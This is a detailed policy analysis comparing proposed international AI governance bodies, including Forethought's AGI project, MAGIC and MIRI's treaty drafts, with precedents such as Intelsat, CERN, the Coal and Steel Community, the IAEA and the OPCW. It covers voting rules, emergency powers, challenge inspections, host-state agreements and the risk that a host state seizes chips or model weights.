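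If the rule applies to all equity instead, the United States could not decide alone. A major decision would need the support of 66.7% of equity, and the founders start with 67% between them. Until other countries bought shares, any founder with more than a third of a percentage point could block it, so the organisation might need near-unanimity to release its first model.

Forethought gives the United States 52 per cent of "votes" in its summary and 52 per cent of equity in the treaty, so it presumably did not intend either result. The main text requires six of the nine founders to agree to major decisions, which would prevent the United States from controlling them under either count. It would need at least five partners, and any four founders could stop it. A treaty would have to include the six-founder requirement and state whether non-voting shares count towards the total.

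### Intelsat and CERN

Forethought chose Intelsat partly because a small group of states negotiated it quickly and others joined later. Intelsat's first agreement, in 1964, was even more favourable to the United States. Comsat, a private company that Congress had created for the purpose, represented the United States, held 61 per cent of all shares and managed the system. Britain had the next largest share, at 8.4 per cent. The agreement allowed new members to dilute these shares, but the United States would keep just over half.

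Comsat could win an ordinary vote alone. On a long list of matters, including budgets and contracts, a proposal needed at least 12.5 percentage points more of the vote than the largest shareholder held. Comsat therefore needed 73.5 per cent at first, while the other members, with 39 per cent, could not pass anything without it. Forethought's threshold would require the United States to win a similar share of its partners' votes on major decisions. Unlike the 1964 list, however, Forethought's list of major decisions leaves out the budget, so the United States could set the AI project's budget alone.

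The permanent agreement, in force from 1973, ended this arrangement. Each member's share was now based on its use of the satellites, and no member could cast more than 40 per cent of the votes. Substantive decisions needed the support of either four governors with two-thirds of the votes between them, or all but three of the governors, regardless of how many votes they held. The largest shareholder therefore could not make a decision alone or block one that nearly all the others supported. By the 1980s the American share was only about a quarter.

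This history both supports and weakens Forethought's case. The United States did enter an organisation that gave its partners some control, and it later accepted much less than a majority. But Comsat's business depended on foreign governments that wanted to use the system, because an international telephone call needs someone at the other end. A country that has trained a powerful model can run it without anyone's cooperation. The Dutch and the Japanese would have leverage as long as the project needed new chipmaking machines, and less once it had enough chips. The Soviet Union also stayed out of Intelsat and founded a rival, Intersputnik. That was a minor problem for a satellite network, but a rival AGI project could defeat the organisation's purpose.

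CERN's rule is much simpler. Each member state has one vote in the CERN Council, whatever it pays. A simple majority decides most questions, but appointing a director-general requires two-thirds of all members, and admitting a new member requires unanimity. Germany, the largest contributor, pays about a fifth of the budget and has the same vote as Bulgaria.

Several features of CERN make equal votes tolerable. No member pays close to half the budget, so no government can complain that the others are spending mainly its money. CERN also publishes its results, which leaves members little to fight over once the experiments are done. A country that loses a vote at CERN can still study particles elsewhere, whereas a country that lost one at MAGIC, which Miotti and Wasil call a "CERN for AI", would have no lawful alternative. Equal votes would suit MAGIC's smaller members, but they would be hard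 to justify to a state that supplied most of the money and had to close its own projects.

CERN's way of directing research would be easier to copy. Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* lists the features that a European association of AI laboratories considers essential to CERN's success. They include a treaty, purely public funding and independence from industry and from any single nation. Each member also appoints one scientific and one political delegate. A weighted council could do the same, so that some of the people voting on a training run would understand it. Under Forethought's proposal, funding would not be purely public, since companies could buy equity, and one or more companies would do the research under contract. A company might have a great deal of influence even without a vote if only its engineers could run the project.

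### The Coal and Steel Community and the IOCCR

The IOCCR would put most frontier chips in a few monitored sites and supervise all advanced AI research there. Its decision-making follows that of the European Coal and Steel Community, which France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg founded in 1951 to place the industries they would need for another war under common control.

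The Community's main organ was a High Authority of nine people. Governments chose them, but the treaty forbade them to take instructions from any government, and they decided by majority. The High Authority could fine companies, ban cartels and raise a levy on coal and steel production. The levy gave it its own income, so no government could cut off its funding by refusing to agree on a budget, as either the United States or China could do to the CTB.

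For some important decisions, the High Authority needed the assent of a Council with one minister from each state. The usual rule was a majority that included at least one state with 20 per cent of the Community's coal and steel production, which in practice meant France or Germany. Either could lose a vote, but the four other states could not overrule both. A compute council could use the same rule for votes to tighten limits, with the United States and China in place of France and Germany. The Community also had an assembly of parliamentarians, which could dismiss the whole High Authority by a two-thirds vote, and a court that heard complaints against the High Authority's decisions.

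Speed is one reason for choosing this model. Robert Schuman, the French foreign minister, announced the plan in May 1950, and the institutions were at work by August 1952. The IOCCR would start with a similarly strong executive. Its leaders would serve fixed terms, governments would check its power, and a parliament could dismiss it. The IOCCR could use advanced AI only for limited purposes, such as making AI systems safe and improving defences against their misuse. Later it would shift to monitoring and return part of the compute to national governments. Their quotas might reflect population and need, which would suit India much better than Forethought's shares.

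A large minority of member states could also impose a pause that the executive opposed. A similar rule would apply to remote off-switches on the chips, with about 30 per cent of members as an illustrative threshold. In an organisation of twenty, six states could then shut a project down. This makes dangerous work easy to stop even if two or three large states want to protect it. It also lets six states threaten a shutdown to win concessions on other issues, which may be why the design allows a threshold above half.

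The Coal and Steel Community is a weaker precedent for running a laboratory than for regulating one. Companies and governments kept ownership of the mines and steelworks that the High Authority regulated, whereas the IOCCR would control the chips. The High Authority was also less independent in a crisis than the Community's treaty suggests. When coal piled up unsold in 1959, the High Authority asked for power to impose production quotas, and the Council refused. If member governments disagreed about an emergency, they might overrule a compute authority's executive when its independence mattered most.

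| Organisation | Votes | Could the largest contributor decide alone? | Could it block alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat, 1964 | By investment; United States 61% | Yes, on ordinary matters | Yes |
| Intelsat, 1973 | By use, up to 40% | No | Not if all but three governors agreed |
| CERN | One for each state | No | Only on matters that need unanimity, such as new members |
| Coal and Steel Community, Council's usual rule for assent | One for each state; majority must include France or Germany | No | No |
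| Forethought's main text | By equity; United States 52% | Yes, on ordinary matters | Yes |

Rufo Guerreschi, who campaigns for a coalition inspired by the Baruch Plan, starts with the method of negotiation. Under his *Harnessing AI Risk Initiative*, a group of states and non-governmental organisations would launch an assembly modelled on the American constitutional convention of 1787, aiming to bring in both AI superpowers together. The assembly would design a federal organisation for AI and would therefore decide its vote weights.

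The assembly would first need its own voting rule, which could largely determine the outcome. At the 1787 Constitutional Convention, each state delegation had one vote, which gave the small states enough strength to insist on equal representation in the Senate, while population determined the seats in the House of Representatives. Both chambers must agree to pass a law. Forethought's main text has a similar double test for major decisions, with money in place of population, so an assembly might well arrive at something like it. It is unclear whether the United States would attend an assembly in which it had one vote.

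### One state and the only permitted laboratory

The case for weighted votes is that foreign governments would have more votes in a project where the United States held 52 per cent than under the most likely alternatives. Forethought argues that these are an American government project or private development, mainly in the United States. Most leading AI companies are American, and an international laboratory without the United States would be a second-rate competitor. The United States would gain from a joint project through partners to share the cost, access to foreign researchers and a more secure supply of chips.

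Forethought also lists threats that other countries could make, such as withholding chipmaking machines or building a rival project. It thinks these threats need not be very credible, because the United States would give up so little. The small concession makes the plan easier for Washington to accept, but it also means the partners would win little.

With 52 per cent of the vote, the United States would control the only laboratory where anyone may build AGI, except on major decisions, which require two-thirds. Forethought's list of major decisions leaves out some choices that could matter just as much, including the size of the next training run, the budget and the level at which outside developers need permission. If these counted as ordinary decisions, the United States could raise that level for its own companies or refuse permission to a German one. If it could not get two-thirds for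 deployment, it could still fund larger and larger models until its partners felt they had no choice but to agree.

Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter edition of the same note, concedes in its footnotes that the plan underrepresents most of the world's population. It argues that the plan may still be the best feasible option if the project needs the United States and the United States would not accept less favorable terms. The argument depends largely on that last assumption, for which the note has no direct evidence. Intelsat's first agreement supports the assumption and its second weakens it, although by 1973 the United States had already had majority control for nine years.

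As physical safeguards, leaders of all the founding members would also have kill switches for the data centres, and the organisation would encrypt each model's weights and divide the key so that at least six of the nine founders would be needed to unlock them. The divided key is more useful than the kill switches because it would enforce an equal vote for each founder even if a government ignored the treaty. It would not help much after the founders had unlocked a model for use, since a copy would then be running in somebody's data centre.

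A kill switch is much cruder than a vote. Canada would not destroy a trillion-dollar investment over a budget dispute, and the United States would know that. Forethought doubts that the United States would tolerate foreign switches at all and offers a milder version, in which each founder owns part of the chips and can destroy only its own. A founder with 2 per cent of the chips could then do little more than make a costly protest.

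The United States might agree to participate with fewer votes. At the International Monetary Fund, it has about 16.5 per cent of the votes, and the most important decisions need 85 per cent, so it can block them but cannot make them alone. An AGI project could give the United States 34 per cent and require two-thirds for all important decisions, including those on budgets and compute limits. The United States could then stop any training run it considered dangerous, but would need partners to start one. Decisions would be slower and deadlocks more common. Forethought wants ordinary decisions to be quick, which matters if competitors are close behind. Delays are less of a threat to a laboratory with a monopoly, and its founders may want it to pause.

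Forethought's arrangement would at least be temporary, with members agreeing on a permanent one within five years of the development of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Intelsat also began with interim terms, and the United States lost its majority when they ended. But a government with five years' control of AGI might no longer need its partners, and so might not need to negotiate with them, an advantage that communications satellites could not give any country. It could also block new terms, because amendments need a two-thirds majority. A safer treaty would require members to renegotiate the shares before AGI existed, for example when the organisation's models began to do most of its research, and would automatically reduce the American share if they failed to agree.

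## What the director and inspectors could decide without the council

A council could not make every decision in time. The IAEA's Board usually meets about five times a year, but a data centre with 100,000 H100s running at half their peak speed could finish a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in both MIRI drafts, in less than six hours. If someone discovered that a new method made runs of that size dangerous, developers who already had permission could complete dozens of them before most delegates had instructions from their governments.

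Both drafts therefore let the staff act first in an emergency, and the council confirms or drops the decision afterwards. They also let the staff make many everyday decisions, some of which could matter more than the emergency ones.

### An emergency change, step by step

*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the full text of the September 2025 draft from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, lets the director-general change three things immediately if waiting would pose a security risk: the compute thresholds for training, the largest cluster that owners may keep outside monitored facilities, and the boundaries of restricted research. The change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. Scher and colleagues' November draft keeps this procedure nearly unchanged for the first thirty days. Neither draft names anyone else to judge whether there is a security risk, so the director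 presumably does.

Suppose researchers find a way to train equally capable models with a tenth of the compute, and the director lowers the limit from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP the same day. The United States objects, and every other government supports the cut.

| Stage | September draft (ISIA) | November draft (CTB) |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | The lower limit takes effect | The lower limit takes effect, unless the United States can veto it at once |
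| Days 2 to 30 | The director looks for consensus on the council | The director tries to persuade Washington |
| Council decision | Fourteen votes to one keep the lower limit | The United States withholds approval |
| Day 31 | The limit is 10²³ FLOP | The limit is 10²⁴ FLOP again |

Eight of the other thirteen members of ISIA's council could keep the lower limit even if both the United States and China opposed it. Under the November draft, either country could end the lower limit alone.

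The November draft does not make clear whether the United States could veto an emergency change immediately or would have to wait thirty days. The draft does not restrict when a council member may veto a CTB decision, and an emergency change is a decision by the CTB's director. But it also provides that such changes "remain in effect for thirty days", which suggests that the veto applies only afterwards. A treaty should settle this, because an immediate veto would leave the director with almost no power to make emergency changes that either country disliked.

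The old limit would be less dangerous under the November draft than it appears in the table, because monitored runs may use only approved techniques and developers could not openly combine the new method with the old limit. The greater danger would come from small clusters that nobody monitors. The new method could cut the time sixteen H100s need to match a model trained at the old limit from two years to about 73 days.

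The director could respond by lowering the limit on unmonitored clusters, but thirty days is too short for this to work well. Both drafts give states 120 days to find their clusters and move them into declared facilities when the treaty comes into force, and require 14 days' notice of an ordinary chip transfer. Neither sets a timetable for clusters that a later change brings under the rules. Most owners would still be looking for space in a monitored data centre when the change lapsed, and many would probably wait to see whether the council extended it.

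A new research boundary could take effect faster, since a government can tell a few laboratories to stop within a day. But if the restriction lapsed, the researchers could publish their method, and a later vote could not make it secret again. National law might also hinder enforcement, because each state would punish forbidden research through its own agency, and a court might refuse to convict someone for work that an international official had banned only a week earlier.

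The drafts leave two other gaps. They do not forbid the director to issue the same change again on day 31, so a director could keep a limit in force for a year without winning a vote. They also let the director "change" limits, which could mean loosening them. A director might argue, for example, that defending against a cyberattack required a larger model than the rules allowed. A treaty could close both gaps by forbidding the director to repeat a change without new evidence and by restricting the power to tightening limits.

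Secrecy would be harder to arrange. Every developer would infer from a sudden tenfold cut that somebody had found a much more efficient method, and some might start looking for it. The director might have to make a smaller cut than the evidence justified, or brief the council in private and give the public no reasons.

### Staff powers without a time limit

Some staff powers do not expire after thirty days. Under both drafts, the authority can order a pause in "a training run or class of training runs" if monitoring reveals worrying capabilities or behaviour, and the pause lasts until the authority considers it safe to continue. A pause on all runs above 10²³ FLOP would have the same effect as lowering the limit to that level. The September draft does not specify which of ISIA's organs issues the order or require a vote to extend it. If monitoring had revealed anything worrying, a director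 who lost the vote on an emergency limit might therefore get much the same result with a pause.

The November draft gives the staff an even larger power over the running of existing models. If the CTB decides that it cannot verify well enough what some chips are doing, their owners must switch them off, and inspectors must keep checking that they stay off. In a country with a few large data centres, this could quickly shut down most AI services. The CTB must also approve every transfer of AI chips, and any chip factory that the CTB cannot track must stop production. The United States or China could veto these decisions, but Brazil or Germany would have to ask one of them to do so.

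The drafts also differ on exemptions. ISIA could permit a run above 10²⁴ FLOP, such as one for a medical model, only if the director considered it safe and two-thirds of the council agreed. The CTB could grant an exemption without a council vote, as long as there was no veto. The staff could therefore loosen a limit for one project more easily under the November draft, although a lasting cut to the limit would be harder to achieve.

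### Training runs that need American and Chinese consent

For a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the November draft divides the decision between the CTB and two governments. The developer's state first sends the CTB all the training code and data and an estimate of the compute. CTB staff examine the data under supervision and can refuse the run if they do not get enough access. They also agree in advance on small changes the developer may make during training.

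The American and Chinese inspectors then check at the data centre that the code uses only approved techniques, and both must consent in writing. Either can refuse or demand changes, but neither may take data or storage devices away. During the run, the CTB can ask for copies of the partly trained model and pause the work.

The inspectors would represent the United States and China and would presumably follow their governments' instructions, whereas the IAEA Statute forbids staff to take instructions from any government. The arrangement lets each country rely on its own experts instead of trusting an international secretariat, which is an advantage between rivals. But it also gives both governments control over other countries' companies. If a Chinese inspector refused a German company's run, Germany could raise a dispute and would be owed an explanation within five days. If Germany was not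 satisfied, it could go to the council, but any decision against China would need China's agreement.

German companies might worry about their secrets too. The CTB would pass everything it received to the American and Chinese governments, while Germany would have no equivalent right to information about American and Chinese runs. In the September draft, ISIA keeps information about a declared run to itself unless it finds a violation.

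The number of runs could also be a problem. Sixteen H100s can reach 10²² FLOP in about a week. Renting them at $3 per chip per hour would cost roughly $8,000, which many university departments could afford. Each run would need an American and a Chinese inspector on site, and the draft has no deadline for their answer. The CTB could ease the burden by exempting safe categories of work, but either country could veto the exemption.

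Under the September draft, by contrast, a run is approved if ISIA does not reply within thirty days. Staff can extend the period as often as they like by giving notice, and a state can appeal to the director or the council against excessive delays. This protects developers from neglect, but an overworked office could let a dangerous run through by missing the deadline. The November rule guards better against that mistake but would considerably hinder harmless research.

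### Who can stop a challenge inspection

A challenge inspection is one that a state demands at short notice because it suspects another state of cheating. Both MIRI drafts cite the Chemical Weapons Convention as their model and quote its provision that every party may request an inspection anywhere on another party's territory, but they reverse the convention's voting rule.

Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a requested inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of all council members vote to stop it within twelve hours of receiving the request. They may do so only if they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention. Neither the requesting state nor the inspected state takes part in the vote. The OPCW's council has 41 members, so stopping an inspection takes 31 votes. Abstaining or being absent therefore has the same effect as voting to let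 the inspection proceed.

The director-general has little discretion. He checks that the request is in order, chooses the team and notifies the inspected state at least twelve hours before the team arrives. The council's discussion must not delay any of this. If the request was abusive, the council can consider making the requesting state pay some of the costs.

| Question | Chemical Weapons Convention | September draft | November draft |
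|---|---|---|---|
| What happens if the council does nothing? | The inspection goes ahead | No inspection | No inspection |
| What vote decides? | Three-quarters of all members can stop it | A majority must approve it | The United States and China must both approve it |
| Can the inspected state vote? | No | Yes, if it is on the council | Yes, if it is on the council |
| Who settles the team? | The director-general | The requesting and inspected states both approve it | The requesting and inspected states both approve it |

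Suppose the United States suspects that China is hiding a data centre. It would need seven other votes on ISIA's council to approve an inspection, and China could vote against. Under the Convention's rule, neither country could vote, and the inspection would go ahead unless twelve of the other thirteen members voted to stop it. Any two of those members could therefore ensure that it went ahead by not voting against it.

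Under the November draft, China could block the inspection because Article X requires consensus on the council and has no clause that excludes the state under suspicion. The United States could block an inspection of its own sites in the same way, and either country could protect an ally. A third state could request an inspection in either country, but that country could block it.

Scher and colleagues rely partly on other ways to detect cheating, such as national intelligence services, permanent inspectors at declared data centres, and whistleblowers, who could apply for asylum. A refusal would also look suspicious. These measures would help, but there would be no permanent inspectors at an undeclared data centre. If the evidence stayed ambiguous, the accusing government might have to choose between doing nothing and taking what the draft calls protective actions, which range from sabotage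 to military strikes.

Even an approved inspection could fail over the choice of inspectors, because both drafts require the inspected state to approve the team. The authority would keep lists of acceptable inspectors to avoid disputes when an inspection is due, but neither draft requires a state to accept enough inspectors. A state could reject everyone and blame the secretariat. Letting states object only before an inspection is requested, and requiring each to accept a minimum number of inspectors, would solve most of this problem.

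After approval, the state would have 24 hours to give inspectors access. Officials could watch the site in the meantime and search people and vehicles as they left. That should stop anyone from removing thousands of chips, but an operator could erase a model and its training records in much less than a day. The inspection would therefore be better at finding hidden hardware than at proving what its owner had done with it.

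States may not use even a strong right to request an inspection. No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in 1997. In April 2018 the United States and its allies bombed Syrian sites a week after a chemical attack in Douma. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested an inspection instead. Governments may hesitate because a formal accusation strains relations and an inspection that finds nothing embarrasses the accuser. The Convention's voting rule is therefore untested, and nobody knows whether a major power would open a sensitive site if too few council members voted to block the inspection.

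The United States and China might accept a fixed number of inspections by right more readily than the Convention's rule. New START, the American–Russian nuclear treaty of 2010, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year without a vote, though only at sites that the treaty listed. Both MIRI drafts cap challenge inspections at 20 a year in any one country. If the November draft let each of its two leading members use, say, five of those without the other's consent, neither could use its vote to block the inspection of a suspected site, and the cap would still limit harassment.

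### What the IAEA's director-general can do alone

The IAEA Statute makes the director-general the agency's chief administrative officer, "under the authority of and subject to the control of the Board". The director hires and organises the staff but must follow regulations the Board adopts. The Statute gives the director no power to change what states must do, even temporarily.

The director has more freedom to carry out rules that states have already accepted. Once the Board has approved a safeguards agreement with a state, inspectors can visit declared nuclear sites under the agreement's terms without a Board vote on each visit. In states that have also accepted the Additional Protocol, whose model text the Board approved in 1997, inspectors can look for undeclared material elsewhere, often with a day's notice.

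In February 1993 Hans Blix, then director-general, requested a special inspection of two sites that North Korea had not declared. He did not need the Board's permission to ask, but when North Korea refused, he had to go to the Board. The Board supported his request and in April reported the country to the Security Council. North Korea never allowed the inspection.

Neither MIRI draft lets the director demand a challenge inspection without the council, although staff analysis can prompt the council to consider one. The director could therefore lower a worldwide limit alone but could not send inspectors to an undeclared building. It would be easier to defend letting the director order inspections but not lower limits, because an unnecessary inspection inconveniences one site for a few days, whereas an unnecessary cut could stop hundreds of projects. The director might still need both powers,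 but the case for acting without a vote is at least as strong for inspections as for limits.

### Appointing and recalling the director

A director with such powers could make enemies among the governments that control the appointment. The rules for choosing and removing one differ considerably.

| Body | Who appoints the director | Length of term | Who can recall the director |
|---|---|---|---|
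| IAEA | The Board, with the General Conference's approval | Four years; the Statute sets no limit on reappointment | The Statute's article on staff has no procedure |
| OPCW | The plenary, on the council's recommendation | Four years, renewable once | The Convention has no procedure |
| ISIA | Two-thirds of the council | Four years, renewable once | Two-thirds of the council |
| CTB | The United States and China together | Four years, renewable once | The council, presumably by consensus |

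The OPCW's director is responsible to both the plenary and the council, according to the Convention's text on acts.co.za. In October 2017 the council recommended the Spanish diplomat Fernando Arias for the post by consensus, as Diplomat Magazine's *Ambassador Fernando Arias of Spain appointed next OPCW Director-General* (2017) reported. His predecessor, Ahmet Üzümcü, had to leave after eight years, the maximum. The MIRI drafts copy the term limit but give the plenary no part in choosing the director. Most states bound by a director's emergency decisions would therefore have no vote on the director's appointment.

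The OPCW's members removed its first director, José Bustani, even though it had no recall procedure. In April 2002 the United States accused him of mismanagement and called for his removal. Bustani said the United States objected to his attempts to bring Iraq into the Convention. A special session of the plenary dismissed him by 48 votes to seven, with 43 abstentions, so about a third of the members voted for his dismissal. An international tribunal ruled the following year that the dismissal was unlawful, but the OPCW already had a new director.

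A written recall procedure like ISIA's would be an improvement, because if the whole council voted, six members could protect a director who had angered the largest contributors. But neither draft lists grounds for recall, so the council could dismiss a director for a sound but unpopular decision. Limiting recall to misconduct or incapacity would prevent this, and the council could still undo a bad emergency decision by letting it lapse.

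Under the November draft, either the United States or China could refuse the director a second term, though presumably neither could dismiss the director on its own. A director who wanted a second term would have good reason not to tighten a limit against either government's wishes, particularly in the fourth year. A single seven-year term would remove that incentive, but it would also leave a weak director in office for longer.

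Governments that came to distrust the office could try to reduce its powers by amending the treaty. Under the September draft, any single party could block the amendment and preserve the director's emergency power. Under the November draft, the United States and China could abolish it by themselves. A party that objected could leave only after giving twelve months' notice, and it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters.

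## Host states and the location of chips

A council can vote to stop a training run, but the people who could physically stop it work in a data centre under the host country's laws and police. A compute authority could have a headquarters for its council and secretariat, data centres for the chips, and a laboratory if it did its own research, and these could be in different countries. The IAEA has its headquarters in Vienna and laboratories at Seibersdorf, outside Vienna, and in Monaco, while the reactors it inspects belong to states around the world.

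A hostile host state could do less harm to an authority's headquarters than to its laboratories or data centres. It could refuse entry to delegates or spy on the files, which would include a register of everyone's chips, but the staff could work from another city within weeks. A host that took over a laboratory would get the newest models, and one that took over data centres would get the chips themselves. The authority could not ship a hundred thousand chips out of the country against the host's will.

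### What a host-state agreement contains

Under the IAEA's 1957 agreement with Austria, Austrian officials may not enter the headquarters on duty without the director-general's consent, and Austria may not search or confiscate the agency's property. Staff have immunity for what they do in their jobs. Austria must police the surroundings and let delegates and staff travel to and from the building, whatever its relations with their governments. The agency may not shelter anyone from arrest. If electricity or water runs short, Austria must treat the agency's needs as equal to those of its own essential government offices. Arbitrators settle disputes under the agreement.

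A host can break such promises. The United States hosts the UN in New York under a similar agreement, but in 1988 it refused a visa to Yasser Arafat, the chairman of the Palestine Liberation Organization. The General Assembly voted 154 to two to move its debate on Palestine to Geneva, which was possible because a debate needs little more than a hall and interpreters.

The IAEA's agreement with Kazakhstan, signed in 2015, is a closer model for chips because it protects a valuable stock. The agency keeps up to 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium at a metal plant in Oskemen, as a reserve for states that cannot buy reactor fuel elsewhere. The IAEA owns the uranium and decides who may have it. Kazakhstan stores and guards it, regulates its safety, and pays for the store's electricity, heating and staff. Kazakhstan has no ocean port, so the IAEA needed transit arrangements with Russia and China.

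This arrangement is fairly safe because Kazakhstan would gain little by seizing the uranium. It already mines more uranium than any other country, and the stored uranium would need much more enrichment before anyone could make a bomb from it. No host would be as safe for chips, since any government with enough electricity and some good engineers could use them.

An agreement for a large data centre would also need stronger terms on electricity supply than either of these. With their servers and cooling, a million H100s would draw about 1.4 gigawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Austria can easily promise to supply power to an office building, but a government facing winter blackouts would find it much harder to put a foreign-controlled data centre ahead of a city's heating. The agreement would have to provide a dedicated power station or fix in advance the order in which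 the grid operator disconnects customers.

Inspectors' right to enter the site would also matter more. If a site held chips that China and the United States both worried about, each would want its own inspectors there permanently, with visas that the host could not cancel during a dispute. The host's police could guard the fence while the authority's staff controlled the machine halls. The authority would also need communication lines to the site and the right to import spare parts.

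Arbitration takes months, which is too slow if a government seizes a data centre. The agreement could list a few events that immediately count as a breach, such as locking out inspectors or cutting their communications for more than a day. Other governments could then respond without first arguing about whether the host had an innocent explanation.

### The 1946 answer to seizure

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, written by American consultants in 1946, said that a UN force at nuclear plants might be desirable but would be "little more than a token" against the army of a host government that wanted to seize them.

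The consultants proposed instead to put similar plants and stockpiles in several countries. If one country seized those on its soil, the others would still have theirs, so "the act of seizure need not place them at a disadvantage". The Authority's charter would contain the plan for distributing the plants. They wanted this protection to survive even if the Authority or the UN itself collapsed.

In 1946 all the important nuclear sites were in the United States. Hanford made plutonium, Oak Ridge enriched uranium, and Los Alamos designed the bombs. Other countries could only trust American intentions or start secret programmes of their own. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* said these countries would feel safer as the Authority built dangerous plants within their borders, and that the full handover of plants and stockpiles would take years.

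The consultants also wanted to make a seizure less useful. The Authority would keep stocks small, choose safer plant designs and, where possible, "denature" its material by mixing in other forms of the same element to make it unsuitable for bombs. The consultants estimated that a state would then need a year or more after a seizure to make enough weapons to affect a war. The seizure would be an unmistakable warning to other states, which could use that time to prepare.

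The Authority would choose the host countries for strategic reasons, and each country would choose the site within its borders. Hosts would benefit from the plants because they would produce a great deal of heat as a by-product. The Authority could hand over electricity or steam at the plant, and the host could use it as it liked. Safer reactors would raise fewer strategic concerns, so countries might bid for them.

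The plan's balance among the major powers would do little for a country too small to get a plant. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* says the Authority should consider political conditions that might make control difficult, but keeping the balance might require putting plants in countries with those conditions. Denaturing also turned out to be weaker protection than the consultants had hoped, since a state can still make a bomb from low-quality plutonium.

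### Where the AI designs would put their sites

The AI proposals differ a great deal in how closely they follow this plan.

| Proposal | Headquarters | Joint laboratory | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's November 2025 draft | Not named in the article that sets up its organs | None | In declared facilities on each party's territory |
| MAGIC | No separate headquarters proposed | One neutral site, with Singapore as an example | For the most advanced training, at MAGIC |
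| GUARD, in the executive summary of "A Narrow Path" | Not named | Not named | No distribution given |
| Forethought's project | Not named | Contracted companies do the research; no site named | Half in the United States, half in other founding states |

Scher and colleagues would leave large data centres where they are, under private ownership. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a larger facility, but they could keep using them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Inspectors must be able to reach every site, and a possible standard in the draft is that each site be within 12 hours of an airport with scheduled international flights. A state may not spread its chips across so many sites that monitoring becomes impractical, and the CTB can order it to consolidate them further.

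This is the least disruptive of the plans because nobody has to send chips abroad, but it preserves the existing distribution of computing power between countries. In 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the world's known AI supercomputers, and China had about 15 per cent. If the agreement collapsed, the United States would start with about five times as much computing power as China, so the plan would not provide the strategic balance that the consultants of 1946 wanted.

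Scher and colleagues rely instead on being able to see and disable the chips. Inspectors can watch a few large sites more easily than thousands of small ones, and other states could more easily shut those sites down or destroy them. The draft doesn't require data centres to be far from cities, partly because states could probably disable them without much harm to people nearby. However, concentrating the chips in a few sites also makes them easier for the host government to take. A government that broke the agreement would already know where the chips were and could use its own police to seize them.

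Hausenloy and colleagues suggest Singapore as the site of MAGIC's single laboratory because of its technical expertise, stable government, and good relations with both the United States and China. Because Singapore is small, it would be less tempted than a great power to use the laboratory to dominate other countries, but it would also be less able to defend the laboratory against a great power. Electricity would be a constraint too. Singapore's data centres have a total capacity of about 1.4 gigawatts, and a laboratory with a million H100s would need roughly that much again.

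Hausenloy and colleagues also consider a network of fewer than ten laboratories, each with its own scientific direction. This would reduce the damage if one host misbehaved, and different groups might find safer methods faster. But each additional site would be another place to steal from. They suggest researchers could work remotely while the chips stayed together, which is hard to reconcile with their plan to cut the facility off from the internet. Private lines between guarded offices might solve this, but those offices would then need host-state agreements too.

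The executive summary of ControlAI's plan does not specify where GUARD would be located or how it would be protected from its host state. The location would matter a great deal if states became rivals. Miotti's compute-cap treaty leaves both the agency and its location to the same later negotiations. The IOCCR would have only a few sites, where member states could use their collective off-switches against abuse or, in extreme cases, intervene alone.

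Forethought's proposal comes closest to the 1946 plan. It would put half of the project's computing power in the United States and half in other founding states. The American half would make the project more attractive to the US government, and electricity is generally cheaper and easier to expand in the United States than in most of the other likely founding states. If the eight other founders divided their half equally, each would have about 6 per cent of the total, so they could match the United States only if all eight worked together.

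Forethought's proposed kill switches and divided keys are meant to stop the United States from taking full control of the data centres after the project has created AGI. But the United States could also put pressure on many of the people who knew how to run the system. Forethought mentions Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as possible contractors, and all three are American or American-owned.

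### One million chips in one country or five

In one hypothetical case, an authority owns one million H100s, all in a single host state. In another, the chips are split evenly among five host states, with 200,000 in each. In both cases, one host seizes every chip on its territory and starts a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP, fifty times the size of GPT-4's. The chips run at half their peak speed, and the other states have no chips of their own.

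| | One host | Five equal hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Chips the seizing host gains | 1,000,000 | 200,000 |
| Chips the others keep | None | 800,000 |
| Time the seizing host needs | 23 days | 117 days |
| Time the other four need together | They cannot do it | 29 days |
| Time each of the other four needs alone | They cannot do it | 117 days |

With one host, the other states lose all the chips and have to buy new ones, which could take years. With five hosts, the other four could spend nearly three months agreeing on a response and still finish an equal training run first. Training across several countries would probably be slower, because the sites have to exchange updates throughout the run. But even at half the efficiency, the four would have about two months to spare.

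These numbers illustrate the 1946 argument, which works reasonably well for training a new model from scratch. It depends on the other four hosts being willing to pool their chips. If two of them supported the seizing host, that side would have 600,000 chips and the other two states 400,000. Treaty drafters would therefore have to consider which hosts might act together, as well as how many there were.

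### Why chips differ from reactors

Seizure has different consequences if a powerful model already exists, because a thief can copy the model's weights without limit. Uranium is used up, so a host that seizes it has only what was in the building. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, take up two terabytes, which fits on a small stack of drives. A data-centre connection of 100 gigabits a second could send them elsewhere in less than three minutes.

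An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so one copy of this model takes up about 25 of them. The host with 200,000 chips could run at most about 8,000 copies at once. If the other four hosts also had the weights, together they could run four times as many. If only the seizing host had them, the others' 800,000 chips would be of little immediate use.

Dispersal protects chips better than it protects models. To preserve the balance, the authority would have to give every host a copy of the model, which would give spies five places to steal it from. Encrypting the copies and dividing the key would help only until the hosts unlocked the model for use.

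Warning times would also be shorter. The consultants of 1946 counted on a year or more, but a working data centre could start a new job the same day. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that keeping the chips may make this "breakout time" too short. If states destroyed their AI chips and dismantled the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild, but everyone would lose the safe uses of AI.

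Technical limits built into the chips, the nearest equivalent to denaturing, could restore some of this time. A seized chip might be unable to train a large model, or might stop working without a regular permit from the authority. Scher and colleagues expect that developing limits a competent state could not easily break will take another two to five years. Fitting them to existing chips might take a year or two more, if the authority already knew where the chips were.

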